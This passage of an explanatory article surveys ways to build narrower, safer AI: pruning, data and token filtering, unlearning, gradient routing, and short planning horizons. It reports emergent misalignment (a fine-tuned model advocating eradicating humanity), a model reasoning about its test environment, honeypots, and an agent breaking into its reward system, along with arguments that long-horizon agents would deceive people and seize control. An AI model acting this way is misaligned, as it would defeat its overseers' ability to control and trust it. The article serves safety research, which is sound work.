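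The second comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion weights. The narrow task was to predict the next fragment of Python code. Deleting neurons quickly raised the loss, but retraining on Python brought it back down. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did substantially better than models trained from scratch, including those distilled from a larger Llama.

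Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the general model, which is reasonable only if the builder already has one. The most efficient way to get a good Python model was to prune straight away and then retrain, without first training with the penalty that had removed the unwanted skill from the parity networks.

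### Where skills are in the network

It made surprisingly little difference which parts of Llama the researchers deleted. In one test, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model that had lost its lowest-scoring parts was back to the original loss of about 1.3, and a model that had lost random parts had reached 1.301.

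If Python skill depended on its own small set of neurons, random deletion should have done much more damage than deletion by score. Michaud and colleagues conclude that neurons don't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" groups, at least not in a way their scores can detect. Inaccurate scores may partly explain the result. The logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels between layers, so choosing channels by score was close to choosing at random.

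Retraining also reduces the difference between a good and a bad choice of which neurons to delete. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) measured performance before retraining, using models specialised in mathematics or code. They compared each neuron's activity on the specialist task with its activity on ordinary questions and dialogue. Deleting the neurons least specific to the task consistently harmed performance on it less than random deletion did. Deleting the most task-specific 10% destroyed the specialist skill, while answers to ordinary questions stayed relatively stable.

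In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found even smaller critical parts among attention heads, which move information between different places in a text. Switching off five heads cut scores on a skill such as mathematics or coding by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. But when they kept the critical heads and switched off most of the others, the model still did badly at the skill. Building a narrow agent requires isolating a skill, which is much harder than breaking it.

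### What pruned models can still do outside their domain

The most important safety question is what a pruned model can still do outside its domain. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure this, but several studies from 2026 did. Siam and colleagues found that their pruning changed answers to ordinary questions and dialogue more than random pruning did. But they measured similarity to the original model's answers, and a different answer can still be a good one. The pruning also made a code model with 7 billion weights worse at programming. The model solved 85% of a set of problems before losing 35% of its neurons and 43% afterward, and retraining brought it back only to 68%.

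Pruning has worked better on mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The experts are fairly specialised. According to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), keeping the half that matter most for code preserved 81.3% of code's normal routing, compared with only 38.0% when the half that matter most for Wikipedia text were kept instead.

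Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from a Qwen model with 36 billion weights, choosing which to remove mainly by their importance for code. Jha measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose by 2% on code, from 5.38 to 5.49, and by 131% on general conversation, from 5.20 to 12.00. The model's score rose from 89.0% to 89.6% on one set of programming problems but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on another.

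This is good evidence that pruning can make a model narrower, but perplexity doesn't reliably show what a model can do. When Jha removed half the experts at random, the model predicted code better than the original, with a perplexity of 4.82, but solved only 31% of the first set of problems. A model with poor perplexity on conversation might still be able to plan or persuade, but nobody tested that.

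Two of Jha's other results are discouraging for safety. In one, Jha tried keeping only the experts that mattered much more for code than for general text. The resulting model solved only 20% of the problems, because it had lost experts that every subject relies on. A coding specialist made this way therefore has to keep many general-purpose experts.

The other is that retraining restored some of the conversational ability that pruning had removed. Removing three quarters of the experts had raised perplexity on general conversation to 30.9. Jha then retrained the model on the original model's answers to a mixture of prompts, about 30% of them general. Its score on the first set of problems rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, but its perplexity on conversation fell to 9.4, lower than that of the model that had lost only half its experts.

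A builder may be able to avoid this by leaving general material out of the retraining data. *ShortOPD* (2026) retrained a pruned model on different mixtures of data. Without code in the mixture, the model solved only 0.6% of a set of programming problems. Without general instructions, its code scores improved, but its mathematics and open-ended answers got worse. What a pruned model can do depends heavily on retraining, so the builder should test it afterwards.

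#### A comparison on translation

In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) provide a rare comparison of several ways to build a narrow model for the same task. They pruned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and compared the results with two existing translation models. An automatic grader scored the translations from 0 to 1.

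| Model | Weights | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, the original general model | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| Half the experts removed, no retraining | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| Three quarters removed, then retrained | 6.6 billion | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| TranslateGemma, a general model adapted to translation | 4.3 billion | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model | 3.3 billion | 0.918 | 0.784 |

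The adapted general model was the best translator. The comparison isn't quite fair to pruning, because Martin and colleagues retrained the pruned model on only 10,000 synthetic examples, while the other two models had far more training in translation. They also tested only translation, so the scores can't show which model is narrowest. But the dedicated model scored close enough to the others that a builder who cares about safety might accept its lower score.

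#### Damage to agent skills

An agent also has to use tools, and pruning can damage this skill before others. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small general models. Before retraining, the models kept at most 5% of their original score for calling functions and at most 7% for mathematics. Pruning can also weaken a model's safeguards. After a correction for guessing, the models kept between 29% and 64% of their ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones.

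*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) studied agents that control household devices. As pruning increased, the models began to pick the wrong device or setting while they could still choose the right kind of operation. Such an agent might correctly decide to turn down the heating but do it in the wrong room. A builder who checks only that the agent's commands have a valid format would miss this error.

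### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that aren't in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained unrequested security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

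According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the effect appeared in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the data presented as teaching material. The assistant's implied intentions therefore seem to matter more than the flaws in the code.

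The problem also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Correct answers didn't cause broad misalignment, but both kinds of wrong answer did, and subtle errors were slightly worse on average. When someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

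Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A likely explanation is that playing a malicious character makes bad car advice easier to predict, so training strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original training data. That character then affects everything else the model can do. A chess engine trained on bad moves would only play bad chess, because it has no other abilities for the training to affect.

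The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues tested for eight harmful behaviours, using a scale on which 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores across their 13 datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The Qwen3.8-27B score may be so low because the way they applied LoRA left much of that model's network untouched. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero. The study used one training run for each combination and relied on AI judges.

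Domingues and colleagues also found that a short test can miss the problem. The models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original study, but a larger test showed a rise of 0.18 in discrimination. A builder should therefore test a fine-tuned agent for several kinds of misbehaviour, using questions from outside its domain.

Small details of the training data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained this. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models trained on harmful advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues used just 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Domingues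 and colleagues caution that some remedies only hide misalignment until a particular context brings it back. Adding general conversation also makes it harder for a builder to get the model to forget everything outside its job.

An ordinary builder wouldn't deliberately train on bad advice, but might collect code full of security flaws without checking it. Wang and colleagues' results with human-written data are fairly reassuring. They saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

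### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can carry traits from a teacher model to a student model even when no reader could find those traits in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as the cat, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, leaving out the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

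Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset and varied the size of the LoRA adapter. One student, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. Training a medium-sized adapter on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised this to 50.4%. Much smaller and much larger adapters produced a weaker effect or none, and fine-tuning all the weights produced none.

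How often a student mentioned wolves also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each conversation. The student that mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers had the same instructions in training and testing. When it was tested without those instructions, the rate was only 12.9%. With a different set of instructions in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That may be right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI hasn't published the fine-tuning method that service uses.

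Filtering synthetic data by content may not be enough to keep a teacher's unwanted traits out of the student. It is safer to check the teacher for those traits first, then test the student for them with the instructions it will have in use. The open-model experiments fine-tuned students that already had general training, so they provide little evidence about a network trained from random weights.

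## Keeping dangerous subjects out of a model's training

A builder who needs a general model can still try to keep it from learning particular subjects, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. The builder can filter the subject out of the training data, or use gradient routing, which confines what the model learns about the subject to a small set of weights that the builder later deletes. Unlearning, which tries to remove a subject after the model has learned it, takes less compute than either method but tends to leave much of the knowledge in place.

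### Unlearning with RMU

Researchers who test whether a limit survives tampering usually compare it with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), according to Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them to the next layer. RMU adjusts a few layers so that text from the forget domain produces numbers close to a fixed random list, while other text produces the same numbers as before. It minimises

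*L* = ‖*h*(*x*_F) − *c·u*‖² + *α*·‖*h*(*x*_R) − *h*₀(*x*_R)‖²

where *x*_F and *x*_R are texts from the forget and retain domains, *h* is the layer's output in the altered model and *h*₀ its output in the original. The random direction is *u*, *c* sets its length, and *α* sets how strongly RMU protects the retain domain. Whenever a forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive noise.

Trying to remove a subject from a trained model can make the model look much more ignorant than it is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used RMU, an unlearning method, to try to remove medical knowledge from a model, which raised its loss on medical text to 10.73. The model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and predicts. Guessing evenly among them would give a loss of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, so the model was barely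 better than random. But its loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, probably because RMU had changed only three layers.

### Filtering documents

The simplest way to prevent a model from learning a subject is to leave out documents about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Their full filter has two stages:

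1. A program searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter discards those above a threshold.

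Most documents never reached the second-stage classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the subject removed from their training data. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. O'Brien and colleagues separated the answers because the original multiple-choice test was easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

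### Filtering tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, but dangerous and harmless material often appear in the same one. In the data that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets some medical text through.

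Token filtering works on the individual words. Suppose a sports report says that a goalkeeper missed the final because of a torn meniscus. There are two ways to deal with the last two words:

- **Loss masking** leaves them in the text, but the model gets no training in predicting them. The loss becomes −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ), where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability the model gives to token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others.
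- **Removal** also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking keeps the sentence intact, which helps the model learn from the words around the medical ones. But the model may still learn something about the medical words by using them to predict what follows.

Token filtering requires a label for every token. To get these labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 features related to medicine with Claude's help. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule is meant to capture whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the technical term.

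Running this procedure on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" might refer to an illness or a computer program.

### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small have too few dangerous abilities to measure, so they used medicine as the subject to keep out. Of the subjects they wanted to keep, biology was the closest to medicine.

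They measured the damage in effective compute, the amount of computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If training a filtered model took 30 times its effective compute, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 30. For the largest model, document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30, and token removal by a factor of more than 7,000.

These numbers are easier to understand as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so computing grew with the square of the number of weights. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 7,000). For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest model in the series, the factor of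 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating beyond the measurements.

Loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because the filtering directly stops the model from training on medical words. Exam questions are a fairer test, and on those from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

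Token filtering reduced the correctness of written answers to common health questions by a factor of ten or more. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered data, while filtered data leaves them little to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

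#### Side effects on biology

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison between document and token filtering with models of up to about a billion weights. At the largest size, each method filtered 20% of the tokens. The table shows how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last row shows their own method, which combines document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that changes the weights to *raise* the loss on medical documents.

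| Method | Medicine | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Token filtering did more than twice as much damage to the model's knowledge of biology as document filtering, but it also removed much more medical knowledge. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less damage to biology when both methods remove the same amount of medical knowledge. Suppression did better on both measures and made the knowledge harder to restore. But it still damaged biology, which shows how difficult it is to separate neighbouring subjects.

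#### Imperfect labels

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate even slightly, by adding random errors, made filtering much less effective. A builder with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that might be medical. Larger models can then learn the other subjects from the remaining text, but at any given size this aggressive filtering makes the model worse at everything.

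Filtering also has to start early. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

#### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Even a model that knows little about a subject can learn to refuse questions about it, depending on how the subject was filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

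Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, small filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A builder could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse some kinds of medical questions and answer others.

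### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering fails when dangerous text gets past the classifier. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 to cope with this. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing changes the update to each weight *w* from *w* − *η*·∂*L*/∂*w* to *w* − *η·m*·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *m* is 0 or 1 depending on the weight and the subject of the example.

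Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain and treats the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only the reserved weights.
- For text confidently labelled as safe, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
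- All other text changes every weight as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's advantage over filtering is in how it handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text.

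They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of effective compute lost with each method. A 95% loss is equivalent to a 20-fold slowdown, and a 99% loss to a 100-fold slowdown.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and the related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
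| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the stricter filter did. It was also the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge. The negative numbers for filtering are improvements, because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects.

#### Full and reduced versions from one training run

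A developer could in principle keep the model with its reserved weights for trusted users and release the version without them. This wouldn't work well with the settings used for the table, because even the full model had lost 85% of its effective computing on biology. Shilov and colleagues then loosened the separation, which reduced the full model's loss to 30%. Deleting the reserved weights then raised the loss to 88%, only about an eightfold slowdown. A developer therefore has to choose between keeping more knowledge in the full version and removing more from the reduced one.

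In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. With filtering, each version would need its own run.

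The modules worked as well as filtering when all the data had correct labels. Small adapters, trained afterwards on top of a filtered model, did about as well but interfered with one another when several were active. The modules had a clear advantage when half the labels were missing. With the modules off, the model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

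Even 60% is a mild limit compared with a factor of 7,000. The four subjects made up only about 1% of the training data, so the ordinary model may not have learned much about them either. Roland and colleagues also suggest that small models get better at predicting text on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering doesn't remove. Removal worked better in larger models, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

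Developers may also be able to apply gradient routing to an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model and trains them to hold the hazardous knowledge, so that a developer can delete them. The original experts train on general data without the new ones, which is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay.

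### Viral data in models of DNA and proteins

Developers of biological models already filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes two examples. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, which models proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. It is harder to judge how much ability Evo 2 lost because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

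Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They measured how well the predicted effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. For viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

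The effect of filtering varied widely around this average. In the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Filtering can remove only ability that the model would otherwise have had, and it generally reduced performance most on virus families that the unfiltered model predicted well. A builder should therefore test each dangerous virus family separately. The missing ability was also easy to restore by fine-tuning.

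Leaving a subject out of training still limits a protein model more than a general language model, because a protein model, like a chess engine, can't learn the subject from a textbook.

### Whether a filter could remove general ability

All of these methods limit knowledge, so a model trained without medical text can be as generally intelligent as one trained with it, and it may be able to use medical information that someone gives it later. It may even be slightly more capable, as in the Wikipedia experiment, where filtering out biology improved general knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model good at medicine.

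A builder worried about loss of control would rather remove planning or persuasion, or weaken reasoning in general. But these would be much harder to filter from training data than medicine, which has its own vocabulary and journals. Recipes and military histories contain plans, and advertisements, court cases and love letters contain attempts to persuade. A filter that removed all of this would leave very little ordinary text.

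Research on harmful behaviour gives some indirect evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes from several studies that filtering out a whole field of science seems to have a lasting effect, while filtering out toxic text or a niche scientific topic doesn't. Planning is an ability rather than a tendency, but a model could likewise pick it up from almost anywhere. *Position* (2026), a paper on censorship, says that filters that use language models can remove even abstract concepts and viewpoints. But it doesn't test this, and removing a viewpoint is much easier than removing every example of planning.

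Even a filter that removed every plan from the training data might fail, because models can learn to plan from other subjects. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, training on mathematics alone made a general model much better at planning. That model had already been trained on plenty of ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to plan from mathematics without it. But a builder might have to remove mathematics and code as well, which would make the agent poor at programming.

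Gradient routing needs fewer labels, and it can remove behaviors as well as subjects. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. A model can do its job without reward hacking, but deleting the weights it uses for planning would also ruin its legitimate work. Similarly, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning one domain does more damage to the domain meant to be kept when a model processes the two in overlapping ways.

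A more realistic option is to filter out specific knowledge that would make these abilities more dangerous. Rathi and Radford suggest removing material about how developers test and monitor AI, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. A model that had never read about honeypots might be worse at recognising one. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering but haven't tested this. A model that reasons well might still work out that it is being tested.

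## Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

A builder can try to shorten an agent's planning horizon so that it plans only a few dependent steps ahead, since filtering planning out of the model's training data seems impractical. The reason to do this is that an AI could hardly take control in a single step. It would have to gain access to something, hide what it had done and gather resources, and these early steps would be worth taking only for the sake of later ones.

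Suppose an agent earns one point for each day of work over 30 days. It could instead spend five days breaking into the system that awards the points, earning nothing, and then give itself ten points a day for the remaining 25. An agent that adds up all 30 days compares 30 points with 250 and breaks in. An agent that counts only today's points compares one with zero, so it goes to work, and does the same every day. This protection depends on the early steps earning less than work does. If breaking in earned two points on the first day, the short-sighted agent would do it too.

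### The argument against long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that a reinforcement learning agent that maximises a reward its operators can withhold has an incentive to take control away from people if it gets the opportunity. They argue that agents that plan over the long term, however they were made, also have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, because most long-term goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere.

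They also think that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that can plan beyond the end of a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Evidence from current systems is mixed. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment during testing, which is what an agent would need to behave well only when watched. But the model also cheated fairly openly. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. It added that it could become more worried if future models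 misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Testing has therefore not yet failed in the way Cohen and colleagues predict, but a test that found no misbehaviour in a more capable agent would be hard to interpret. A short planning horizon is attractive because it could remove the incentive to deceive without anyone having to detect deception.

### Why long goals require knowledge of the environment

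An agent with a short horizon may also need to know less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that connects the goals an agent can achieve with how accurately it must know its environment.

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the next state follows with some fixed probability. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, though it may take several attempts.

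The theorem uses two measures of the agent's ability:

- The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of two. One sub-goal can take many moves. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.
- The failure rate *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a *δ* of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

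Suppose that an agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* on every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than one. Anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

#### How the proof works

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, a robot faces a stiff door, and an observer wants to know the probability *P* that one push will open it.

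1. The observer sets a goal that involves *N* separate pushes and offers two ways to achieve it. The robot can press a red button first and then have the door open at most *k* times, or press a blue button first and then have it open more than *k* times.
2. The robot can't change how often a push works, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. The button it presses shows which one it has chosen.
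3. The observer repeats this with higher and higher values of *k*. At first "more than *k*" is the better bet, and later "at most *k*" is.
4. The robot switches buttons close to the median number of openings, which is about *NP*. Dividing the value of *k* at the switch by *N* gives an estimate of *P*.

With ten pushes and a *P* of 0.3, for example, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue when *k* is two and red when *k* is three, which gives the estimate 3/10.

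An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but only while the two alternatives are about equally likely. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random count is far from its average, to show that the switch comes within √(*NP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *δ*)) of *NP*. Dividing this distance by *N* gives the error in *P*. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button takes another, so *N* pushes make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1. For a goal of depth *n*, *N* is therefore (*n* − 1)/2, and substituting this gives the formula above.

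#### What the formula means in numbers

For a *P* of 0.5, a *δ* of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The largest possible error is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075. The table shows the largest possible error at other depths and for an agent that fails much more often.

| Goal depth *n* | Error with *δ* = 0.1 | Error with *δ* = 0.9 |
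|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

The result is useless for goals with a depth of two, because always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At greater depths, making the goals 100 times as deep makes the estimate ten times as accurate. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

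Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the possible error at a depth of 101 and a *δ* of 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times *P*. An agent could therefore be good at long tasks but estimate poorly how often they end in a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals up to a depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the method tolerates some violation of the theorem's conditions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices. It isn't independent evidence that agents built in other ways would have such a model,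 because the researchers built these agents to plan with an explicit one.

#### One-step, randomised and less general agents

A second theorem covers agents whose goals all have to be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't limit the possible values of any transition probability *P*. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the value of *P*, so *P* can't be inferred from the agent's choices. In most environments, a one-step agent still has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that result is.

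Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, ruled out several possible ways around the first theorem. One was to have the agent choose its actions partly at random. Cifuentes proved that the observer can still recover the probabilities if *δ* is below one half, though less accurately. With a *P* of 0.5, a *δ* of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the possible error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. The result also extends to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

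Cifuentes also showed that less general agents contain world models. The either-or goals in the original proof accept a huge number of sequences, because the successful pushes can come in any order. An agent only needs to handle goals that accept two sequences, and the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

### What the theorems mean for a limited agent

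The theorems rule out one kind of narrow agent, which achieves a wide range of long goals in an environment but knows little about how that environment behaves. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment without further training. An agent that can pursue many long, harmless goals on a power grid therefore contains the information needed to pursue harmful ones there.

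But the theorems only cover an agent's knowledge of one environment, and how dangerous a long horizon is depends on what that environment contains. A program that could achieve any goal on a chessboard to a depth of 10,001 would contain a lot of information about chess and none about people or computer networks. So when a job needs a long horizon, there is a case for keeping the domain narrow, as with the drug-discovery robot.

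An agent with a single fixed goal can follow a memorised routine and never learn what would happen if it did something else. A builder may therefore be able to keep an agent from learning this by giving it only one fixed goal, even if that goal takes many steps to reach.

A one-step agent can still contain an accurate model of its environment, which other software could use to plan further ahead. The second theorem shows only that the agent doesn't need such a model. One-step agents can also do serious harm, since a single command can delete a company's database.

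### Training an agent to look one step ahead

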